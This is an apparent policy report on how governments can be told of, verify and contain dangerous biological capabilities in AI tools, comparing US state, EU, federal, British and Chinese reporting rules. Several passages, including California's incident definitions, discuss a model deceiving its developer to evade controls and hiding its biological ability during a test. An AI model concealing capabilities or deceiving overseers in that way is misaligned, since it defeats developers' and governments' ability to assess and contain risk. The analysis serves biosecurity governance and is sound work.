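# When an AI Tool Proves Biologically Dangerous: How Governments Can Disclose and Contain It

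## Dangerous biological capability in AI tools, and who finds it

Biologists use artificial intelligence (AI) to plan experiments, read genomes and design new proteins. Some of the same tools could help a person make a biological weapon or start a pandemic. An AI tool has a dangerous biological capability if it can give real help in designing, making or spreading a pathogen or toxin that could cause mass harm. A finding is evidence that a particular tool has such a capability. A company's tests can produce a finding long before anyone misuses the tool.

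A government that learns of a finding of dangerous capability has to decide whether the evidence is good, whether to limit the tool and whom to tell, with little to guide it. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026) found no existing mechanism that ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and no governance framework equipped to respond to a new hazard in near real time.

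### Two kinds of tool

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, handles many kinds of tasks, including biology. It explains, plans and troubleshoots in ordinary language, and it can also write code. A biological design tool is trained on biological data and predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological parts. For example, AlphaFold2 predicts the shape of a protein.

For a government, general-purpose models and biological design tools differ mostly in who makes them. Training a leading general-purpose model takes thousands of specialised chips, so only a few companies can do it, and officials know who they are. Design tools are cheap to train. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) compares GPT-4, which reportedly cost about $63 million to train, with RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model that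 was trained on eight chips in four weeks for about $10,000 at the time. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, set a special reporting threshold for biological models at 10²³ computing operations. RoseTTAFold used at most 3.7 × 10²⁰, about 270 times less. A rule that covers only large training runs will miss a tool like that, which is as likely to come from a university laboratory as from a company. One survey, cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries.

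General-purpose models and biological design tools are increasingly used together. Many design tools require skill in both biology and computing, and an AI agent (a general-purpose model that can plan and operate other software) can supply part of that skill by choosing the tool, preparing the inputs and interpreting the results. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns that agents may help people use tools they could not otherwise use, and may increase the harm that experts can do with them. It also warns that the combination may have capabilities that do not appear when evaluators test the agent and the tool separately. This makes such a finding difficult for a government to handle, because no single developer is responsible for the combination.

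### Hosted and open-weight tools

A trained model consists of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The developer of a hosted tool keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can refuse certain requests, check who its users are, or switch the tool off. A government that wants any of this done has only one organisation to deal with.

Anyone can download an open-weight tool's weights, and nobody can recall the copies. Deleting the original only stops new downloads from that site. Safeguards are also unreliable, because anyone with a copy can modify it. The developers of Evo 2, a leading genome model, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability to the published model, according to Chan and colleagues. Once such a tool is released, a government has to look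 for barriers elsewhere, such as synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check orders and the customers placing them.

Some general-purpose models are open-weight and some design tools are hosted, so the kind of tool does not determine how much control remains. But design tools are usually open, so that other scientists can reproduce and correct the work. Of 57 leading tools examined closely in the survey, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of those classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. The survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it, which suggests that developers were not generally holding back the riskier ones.

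### Uplift and dual use

Junior researchers have successfully carried out gene-editing experiments with the help of CRISPR-GPT, an AI system that helps plan them. The system's uplift is how much more they could do with it than with the other resources open to them, such as textbooks, a search engine and a patient supervisor. If those resources would have got them just as far, the uplift was zero, however good the system's answers looked. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about danger, arguing that what matters is the risk a model adds beyond technologies people already have.

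The example also shows what dual use means. Help with planning an experiment and working out why it failed is valuable to a medical researcher, and would also be valuable to someone with a harmful aim. A developer can try to block dangerous requests, but removing the skill itself would make the tool less useful to the people it is for.

Uplift depends on the user and the task, so a claim that a tool gives uplift is incomplete unless it specifies both. Chan and colleagues expect a lone novice to gain information but still get stuck in the laboratory, and an expert to gain mainly speed and breadth. A state programme may gain little relative to its existing capability, but that gain could matter more in absolute terms. Controlled studies have so far found more uplift in computer work than in physical laboratory work, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity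 Issues* (2026) cautions that a biological design from an AI tool may not work at all when made.

None of this yields a clear line between safe and dangerous capability. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* predicts that dangerous capability will emerge along a spectrum of uplift, so somebody must choose the point at which help becomes dangerous. Companies also use the word "uplift" in different ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from the US developer of the Claude models, defines it as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. That definition suits investigators looking back at a cyberattack, but in biology governments need to act before there is harm to measure.

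### Who makes a finding

The developer usually has the first chance to find a dangerous capability, because it can test a model before anyone outside the company uses it. Anthropic switched on stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, because the model's scores on the company's own tests had improved. The developer of a hosted tool can also see how people use it. Anthropic's misuse report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse, and says that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which left the company to decide what to pass on. The public learned less. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company did not disclose the researchers' names, institutions or countries, partly because it was unsure of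 their aims. An attempt of this kind shows that somebody wanted help, but it doesn't establish that the tool could give it.

Developers also hire outside evaluators. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests that a firm called Sequitur Research ran for the system card of GPT-6.2 Astra, the document in which OpenAI published the model's test results. The firm measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out on its own, using three harmless stand-in organisms. Such evaluators see a model early, but on the developer's terms. SecureBio, which builds similar tests and would benefit from the federal support it asks for, points out that access varies by company, that companies often set the scope of testing themselves, and that nothing obliges them to act on the results.

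Scientists with no tie to the developer are the people most likely to find dangerous capabilities in open-weight design tools, which they can study without permission. The research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed the 57 leading tools mentioned above. They rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and marked another 15 for case-by-case follow-up, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. It is harder to predict what outsiders will do with their evidence. *how to solve ai biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, briefed government officials in person on how AI could help someone make a biological weapon. It also describes how scientists shared worrying chatbot transcripts with The New York Times, which wrote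 about them in April 2026.

Governments also have their own testers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can assess the models' underlying capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar remit. Its work covers chemical and biological weapons, and its partners include the defence ministry's science laboratory, according to a statement to the UK Parliament.

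Intelligence services approach the problem by investigating people under suspicion. In October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, said the misuse of AI that worried him most was terrorists developing bioweapons or even creating new pathogens (Reuters, *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK*, 2026). He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre (Khanna, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, 2026). A service like MI5 may be the first to know that a plotter is using an AI tool, but it will probably need the developer or a testing institute to judge whether the tool really helps.

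Even so, governments usually learn of a dangerous capability after the developer does. The evidence about a hosted tool is on its developer's servers, and a government institute tests the models that companies give it. Anthropic observes that governments, UN panels and outside investigators used to uncover conventional weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas a developer can now spot some of that work in its own service. Design tools are hard to follow because there are so many of them. RAND, which notes that no dedicated global observatory tracks them, is building one and will reserve the more detailed assessments for trusted governments. Until such an observatory is working, officials may first hear of a dangerous design tool after its makers have published the weights. The delay is shortest where an institute such as CAISI tests a model before release, but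 the agreements for this testing cover only a handful of very large companies.

### Why a biological finding differs from a software flaw

Most official experience with dangerous AI capabilities comes from cyber security. When Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software weaknesses, it gave selected companies and government agencies early access so they could find and fix their own weaknesses first. This is a form of coordinated disclosure, which means first telling those who can defend against a danger and telling the public later, usually after a set time. SecureBio calls it an ad hoc success that depended on one company's choice, and regards the government's later steps, including the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, as improvised.

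Coordinated disclosure works for software because a repair exists or soon will. The maker of the flawed program writes a patch and users install it. Publishing the flaw then does much less damage, so the delay before publication can end.

An AI model can attack a computer system directly, but a biological design harms no one until somebody obtains materials and equipment and does difficult laboratory work. That gives defenders time, and it gives people outside the AI industry, such as DNA suppliers, a chance to stop the project. The later stages are worse than in a cyberattack, because a new disease can't be patched like software. A vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and delivered, and meanwhile a contagious pathogen spreads by itself, though a toxin does not. Pannu and colleagues warn that once large-scale harm begins, there may be little opportunity to stop it.

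A developer can still repair a hosted tool, and suppliers can improve their screening. The Frontier Model Forum cites recent tests in which upgraded screening software caught some dangerous sequences that AI had reworked. But these repairs block only particular routes to misuse and don't make the underlying knowledge harmless, so a government that keeps a biological finding secret until a fix is ready may wait indefinitely.

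### The order of a response

A full response has six steps. Someone reports the finding to an official who can act on it. The government checks whether the danger is real. It restricts the tool, or persuades the developer to. It tells other states, whose residents may be using the same tool. It decides what to publish and what to withhold, since some true information is dangerous to spread (an information hazard). Last, it reviews its response, because a restriction that made sense in the first week may be pointless a year later if safeguards have improved or equivalent tools are widely available.

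Checking comes before restriction because a false alarm can cut off medical research, and publication comes late because it can't be undone. But this order should be flexible. A developer can suspend one function of a hosted tool within hours and restore it just as fast, so a short precautionary limit during the check does little harm. If people abroad have already downloaded an open-weight tool, other governments may need to hear about the possible danger before the check is complete.

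Three invented cases, with the biology left unspecified, show how far the circumstances can differ.

Case A is a hosted chatbot from a large US company, with users in most countries. An evaluator under contract to the company finds that the chatbot gives novices substantial help with a dangerous task. The company has a security team, lawyers, usage records and direct contacts in the US government. The company can change the chatbot the same day, but every change also affects millions of users who have done nothing wrong.

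Case B is a hosted design tool from a twenty-person firm in a European Union country. Its customers are a few hundred laboratories, some outside Europe. One customer, a university scientist, notices that the tool can produce dangerous designs and writes to the firm's general email address. The firm could shut the tool down in minutes, but it has nobody who can judge whether the scientist is right, and the tool is its only product.

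Case C is an open-weight design tool that a university laboratory published with a scientific paper. Eight months later, a researcher in another country discovers the dangerous capability while running a downloaded copy. The university can take down its own page, but laboratories and private individuals on several continents already have the weights, and no one has a list of who they are.

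## Who must tell the government, and when

In each of these three cases, somebody knows that a tool is dangerous before it has harmed anyone. No US law written for AI developers requires them to report a finding at that point. California requires them to report defined types of incidents after they occur, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. With one narrow exception, the incident must already have caused harm. The European Union comes closer to requiring a report of the finding itself, through a code of practice under which developers revise their risk reports when new evidence undermines them.

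These laws also require routine filings, such as a safety report with a new model. The company may report a finding in one of them, but often only when it next releases a model, which could be months after it learned of the danger.

### Incident reports in three US states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning the largest general-purpose ones. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

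- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

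Most biological cases would fall under catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon. A serious finding is evidence of this risk, but the developer must report "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", so the risk alone does not trigger the reporting deadline. An attempt that failed or that the developer blocked would not count, and the wording leaves it unclear whether an attack that injured ten people would.

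Deception is the only reporting trigger that doesn't require harm, and it could occasionally apply to a biological finding. If a model hid its biological ability during an ordinary biology test and so evaded its developer's controls, the developer might have to report it, because the test wasn't designed to provoke deception. The developer would not have to report a model that openly gave dangerous help in the same test.

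That result fits poorly with the Act's stated purpose. California's legislature wrote that incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But the definition that binds developers leaves out capabilities that have emerged without hurting anyone.

Two exclusions further narrow the definition of catastrophic risk. The first covers information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, which is a rough legal version of the uplift test. The second covers harm from a model combined with other software, unless the model materially contributed. Harm could still count if an AI agent operated a biological design tool for an attacker, but lawyers would have to argue over whether the agent or the tool caused it.

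A Californian developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule does not cover an urgent finding unless it qualifies as a critical safety incident.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists this shorter deadline among the main departures from California's law. Reports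 go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office may also consider further reporting requirements, so New York might be able to ask for findings without a new statute. But the Act's examples mostly concern follow-up information and safety plans, and a developer could challenge a rule that went much further.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, repeats the same definitions. It requires reports within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and as a de facto national standard, since developers of leading models operate in all three states. The same gap for biological findings is therefore part of that national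 standard.

The laws also share a limit on who they cover, applying only to developers of frontier models. A frontier model must be trained on broad data, produce general output and adapt to many different tasks, and its training must have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. RoseTTAFold, a protein-folding model, used roughly 270,000 times less. A tool like that would fall outside the laws even if it used more computing power, because a model trained on protein data to predict protein shapes isn't general. A small firm that downloads a frontier model and adapts it for biology is probably not covered either, since a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

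All frontier developers must report incidents, but the fines apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's legislature declared that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. However, its task is to keep them focused on the frontier and on well-resourced developers, so it is unlikely to propose adding small design tools.

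### What routine filings reveal

From the day their laws take effect, California and New York require a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Illinois requires this from 2028. In all three states, the developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A finding made before release should therefore appear there in some form.

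The company may remove details from what it discloses to protect public safety, national security or its own trade secrets. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. But these provisions don't require it to send the full version to the government, so state officials may see only the same shortened summary as everyone else, including anyone who hopes to misuse the model.

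If the company makes the finding a month after release, it has no duty to issue a new report until it releases another model or substantially modifies this one. The company's framework sets out how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of certain risk assessments, normally every three months. The summary covers only risks from a company's internal use of its models, so it need not include a test showing that customers could misuse a chatbot.

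A finding can still have legal consequences. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that knows its model gives dangerous help can't announce that it has found none. A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, so if it promises there to tell the government about a dangerous biological capability, that promise is enforceable. But the company can change the promise if it publishes the new version of the framework and a justification within 30 days.

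Illinois also requires an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor may see unredacted material, which makes it harder for a company to hide a result, but the audit checks whether the company has complied with its duties and does not test the model for danger. California and Illinois also protect employees responsible for managing these risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. The protection applies even if no harm has occurred, but it does not require anyone to report a finding and does not cover outside evaluators working under contract.

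### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, explains that these providers must assess and mitigate biological risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can meet this duty. Other companies may comply in their own way, but the European Commission uses the code to help judge whether they have done enough.

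Article 55 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. A serious incident is one that has led, directly or indirectly, to a harm on the Act's list, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. A single death is enough, which appears to be a lower threshold than the American definition sets, but a finding with no victims doesn't qualify. Companies that have signed the code must make a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

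The code's rules for routine filings go further. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory gives the AI Office a report on the model's risks and why it considers them acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. A convincing test showing that the model helps novices make a biological weapon would normally require an update, even if no one has tried to make one. This rule comes closer than any other discussed here to a duty to report a finding.

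Disclosure still depends heavily on the company's judgement. GovAI complains that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks and what they communicate to the AI Office. Companies use different methods, points of comparison and formats, so officials struggle to tell whether one model is more dangerous than another. The AI Office also has limited information about how companies monitor and respond to new biological findings, before or after release. A company that thinks a result is ambiguous can keep testing, and officials may not know the result exists.

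GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five. Companies would:

- Evaluate the biological risks of trusted-access programmes, which give selected users access on different terms from the general public.
- Set up processes for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological incidents after release.
- Report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse.
- Link each capability threshold to a named response.
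- Report biological uplift in a standard format.

The standard format would probably help officials most, because a claim of uplift means little unless they know who the users were, what task they did and what group they were compared with. It is also sensible to address trusted access, because a company may have tested only the version that ordinary customers use. But some of the recommendations need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code, and companies can decline to follow them until then.

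The table below sets out the incident-reporting duties, with the EU code's risk report added because a finding alone can trigger it.

| Regime | Who is covered | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Harm, or a model deceiving its developer outside a test for deception | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for imminent danger | Exempt from the state's public-records law | Up to $1 million per violation, only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
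| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research at the state's accredited universities is exempt | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority for imminent danger | Exempt from the state's public-records law | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation; same revenue limit |
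| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general; police or another suitable authority for imminent danger | Exempt from the state's public-records law | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation; same revenue limit |
| EU AI Act, incident report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Officials must protect confidential information and trade secrets | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
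| EU code of practice, risk report | Providers of such models that have signed the code | A new model, or evidence that materially undermines the case for accepting its risks | Before release; updates within a reasonable time | AI Office | Officials must protect confidential information and trade secrets | None for breaking the code itself; the Act's fines apply if the company breaches the Act |

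### The US federal government

The Congressional Research Service confirmed in November 2026 that Congress has not given any agency broad authority over AI. The United States also has no general biosecurity law. The main federal rules with enforceable penalties apply to laboratories that handle certain listed pathogens and toxins, not to AI models. Several bills before Congress would set standards for biological data, develop evaluation tools or study the threat from engineered biology. As the Service describes them, none would require developers to report findings.

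Federal officials rely on cooperation instead. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the federal testing centre, evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). If CAISI finds a dangerous capability, the government knows without anyone having to report it. This may be the most useful arrangement the United States has, but it depends on the companies' consent.

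President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which is separate from that month's order against two Anthropic models, set up a larger voluntary system for cyber security. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, develops classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence or any other requirement for advance permission.

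The order does little for biology. A model could be very helpful with a pathogen but poor at hacking, and the NSA's tests would not flag it. Officials with early access could also look for biological dangers, but the order does not require them to, or require the developer to disclose any it has found. Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary scheme may become an informal standard once most large companies take part. If so, the companies will be used to sharing their cyber results with Washington, and a biological equivalent might be easier to add.

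The White House accord of September 2026 covers a broader subject and is just as voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also lists oversight by company boards. The companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

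These controls could help a finding reach senior people inside the company. A laboratory team that discovers something alarming may have to explain it to a board member or an auditor who has no stake in the next release date. The company still decides whether to tell the government, because the voluntary accord creates no legal duty to report and no fine for staying silent. The makers of most biological design tools have not signed it.

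A fourth federal measure, the July 2026 *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, covers plans to make or modify a pathogen in ways that meet the government's definition of dangerous gain of function (roughly, research that could make a pathogen more harmful). The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of biological models, unless an entity of concern, such as a country of concern, is involved. A scientist could therefore build a tool that designs dangerous pathogens and test its predictions on a computer without breaching the policy. The policy would apply once somebody planned to make one of the designs in a laboratory. The White House's November policy on synthetic DNA likewise puts the main responsibilities on DNA suppliers and their customers.

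### The 2023 reporting rule

The United States briefly had a federal rule under which the government could learn of findings before any harm occurred. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government of their plans and disclose the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. The subjects of these tests included biological threats. The order set a lower threshold for biological models, so it could cover some design tools that today's state laws do not. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

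The rule was weaker than it sounds. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that companies never had to run particular tests or report the emergence of particular capabilities. A company that ran few tests therefore had few results to disclose. The rule also did not cover RoseTTAFold, even with its lower threshold for biological models.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a more demanding system for an imagined project in which the US government itself builds very advanced AI. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. The list would specify each capability and how to test for it. The present laws lack the last of these triggers, but a government could apply it to private developers too.

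The proposal also draws on a precedent from intelligence work. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a system for sending urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. During its first year, the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. A private company can't be expected to report as quickly as agencies that already work for the president, and it will want to consult lawyers first. Still, California's 15 days seem long by comparison for a danger the developer has already recognised.

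The state laws may not last. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state regulation of AI, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. All three state laws already let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state approves that rule. A national rule that copied the states' definition of an incident would have the same gap.

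### Britain and China

Britain had no general AI statute at the end of 2025, and its AI Security Institute tested models by agreement with their developers. But section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to withhold, without reasonable excuse, information that a person knows or believes might materially help to prevent an act of terrorism. A company that saw a customer planning a biological attack would have to tell the police. The section probably wouldn't apply to a test showing that some future customer could get help from the model with such an attack, because the test does not point to any particular plot.

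China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain or adjust the model, and report to the authorities. It must also act against users it finds breaking the law, and report them. A provider should therefore have to report a user it catches seeking help with a biological weapon, even if the attempt fails. The US state laws would not require an incident report in that case. The Chinese measures apply less clearly to a company's own test results, because no user has done anything wrong. They also exempt companies and research institutions that develop the technology without offering it to the public.

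### Applying the duties to the three cases

Even if the chatbot's developer in Case A is above every size threshold, it owes no incident report to California, and would owe none to New York or Illinois once their laws take effect, because nobody has suffered harm. The laws apply to developers, so the outside evaluator that made the finding owes no report either, and its contract may require it to keep the finding confidential.

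If the chatbot is still unreleased, the company must summarise the result in its transparency report. If the chatbot is already on sale, the state laws allow the company to delay reporting the result until its next new or substantially modified model. If the company has European users and has signed the EU code, it should also update its risk report for the AI Office, because the finding undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. An American company could thus have to inform officials in Brussels but not in Washington, though it might well choose to call CAISI the same day.

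Case B is the twenty-person European firm with a hosted design tool. The tool isn't a general-purpose model, so neither the EU's duties for such models nor the US state laws apply. The firm may lawfully do nothing about the scientist's email. These reporting duties wouldn't apply even if someone later used the tool in an attack, because each depends on the kind of model as well as the harm.

The scientist in Case B has no duty to tell anyone and no obvious place to send the evidence. The US states let members of the public report critical safety incidents but ask them on the form to explain why the event qualifies, and a finding that hasn't caused harm normally doesn't. The agencies may also choose not to review reports from the public.

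The university in Case C is outside the rules for the same reasons as the firm. New York would exempt a university in that state anyway if it was doing academic research on AI models, and the EU Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The tool's open weights don't change its legal status, because a frontier developer has the same duties whether or not it releases its weights, and a small laboratory has none either way. The researcher abroad who discovers the danger is bound, at most, by local law.

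The size thresholds are therefore only part of the reason the law does not cover small developers of design tools. Removing the revenue test would not change that, and lowering the computing threshold would bring in few of them as long as the law covered only general-purpose models. A rule based on capability would cover more of them, but lawmakers would have to specify which capabilities matter, and most small developers do not know whether their tools have them.

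### Whether a duty to report would discourage testing

If companies had to report every finding to the government, they might test less, test less rigorously or avoid writing down a clear conclusion, because they can't report what they don't know. Present laws largely avoid this problem because they require reports only after harm occurs, and harm is difficult to overlook. There is little evidence yet of how developers would respond to a stricter rule, and California's law is less than a year old. In 2027, the state will begin publishing yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, but these won't show how many tests companies decided not to run.

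One answer is to require testing as well as reporting. The EU does this for the largest models, and a company there that avoids biological tests risks breaching its duty to assess the danger. The US states do it less directly, by requiring large developers to describe their assessments and then follow that description. A company could still choose weak tests. GovAI's standard format for uplift would make this easier to notice, because officials could compare companies' methods.

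Another option is to make reporting less risky for the company. All three US states already keep incident reports out of public-records requests, and a law could add a safe harbour, which legally protects those who report in good faith. Companies would also have a much stronger incentive to avoid testing if every report led straight to a ban. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the threshold for reporting should be well below the one for halting development, so that leaders hear of a problem while there is still time to study it. GovAI's proposal to link thresholds to named responses would let companies predict the consequences of a result, but a company that suspected its model was just above a threshold that triggers an expensive response would have a reason not to measure too closely.

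Large developers also have their own reasons to keep testing, because they need to know what their models can do before selling them to millions of people. Several have published biological test results for years. In their case, the objection is a weak argument against having a duty, though it is a good reason to draft one carefully.

The argument that a duty to report discourages testing is much more persuasive for small developers. The firm in Case B does not test for biological danger now, no law requires it to, and it has nobody qualified to do so. A duty to report whatever it discovered would give it one more reason not to look, and compulsory testing might cost more than it could afford. It would be better to require only that a developer that receives credible evidence of danger from someone else pass it on within a few days, without first deciding whether the evidence is right. The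 scientist has already done the testing by then, so this duty could hardly discourage it, and the firm would only need to forward an email.

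## Where a report goes and how it is protected

Even if the law required the firm in Case B to forward the scientist's email, it would still need to know where to send it. The people who discover a dangerous capability usually can't deal with it alone. A university scientist can't change a company's tool, and a company can't tell from its own records whether a terrorist group is looking for this kind of help.

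O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a plan for getting a finding to people who can act on it. They interviewed 66 experts and adapted the system that security researchers use for software flaws. The plan has three roles: a finder who has the evidence, a coordinator who receives and sorts reports, and defenders who respond to them.

### How coordinated disclosure would work

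The finder may be the developer, an evaluator under contract, an independent researcher or a government tester. An outside finder reports to both the developer and the coordinator. The report gives the tool's name, the tests and their results, the safeguards in place and how sensitive the information is. It leaves out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because a thief could use them to build a competing system.

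Leaving out the training data makes more sense for a chatbot than for a biological design tool. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) lists training on highly sensitive biological data as one reason to scrutinise a model. An official assessing the tool in Case C would want to know early whether its makers had trained it on data about dangerous viruses. A reporting form for biology could include that question without requesting the data itself.

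O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to set up a new office inside the government to act as the coordinator. They suggest several places to put it, including the Commerce Department and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. They estimate that 15 staff and $8 million a year would be enough to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. However, they expect most early reports to come from five to ten leading AI companies. There are more than 1,000 biological tools, so an office that also served their makers and users might need to be larger.

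The coordinator's staff then triage the report, deciding how urgent it is and who should see it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend copying a system that CISA uses to sort software flaws by the response they need, from "Track" to "Act". This is more useful to a busy official than a severity score out of ten, but people still have to agree on what the categories mean. One reader might call a capability high-risk if it could be expected to cause ten deaths, while another might set the threshold at a thousand.

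Reports from known companies and evaluators could carry an electronic signature that moves them up the queue. This would save time, but it would put the scientist in Case B at the back of the queue. O'Brien and colleagues expect independent reports to be less credible on average, though some may be important.

The coordinator then passes the report to a working group of defenders. For biology, the tentative choice to lead the group is the Department of Health and Human Services, and the other members would include disease-control, defence and homeland security officials. Everyone in the group would receive the report at the same time, so no agency would have to guess who else knew. The group would refer any threat that could kill hundreds of people to the president and the National Security Council.

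All this is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability. They have that time only while hostile people don't know about the capability or can't get access to a tool that has it. The developer of a hosted tool can block their access even after the news spreads, but secrecy is the only protection when the tool is open-weight.

O'Brien and colleagues set no fixed period before publication. That suits biology, where a complete fix may never exist, but it could leave a finder waiting indefinitely for a reply. O'Brien and colleagues recognise that finders may go public too early if they have no trusted place to report, and they ask developers to be open about how quickly they respond. The coordinator and the finder could also agree on a date to review whether secrecy is still needed.

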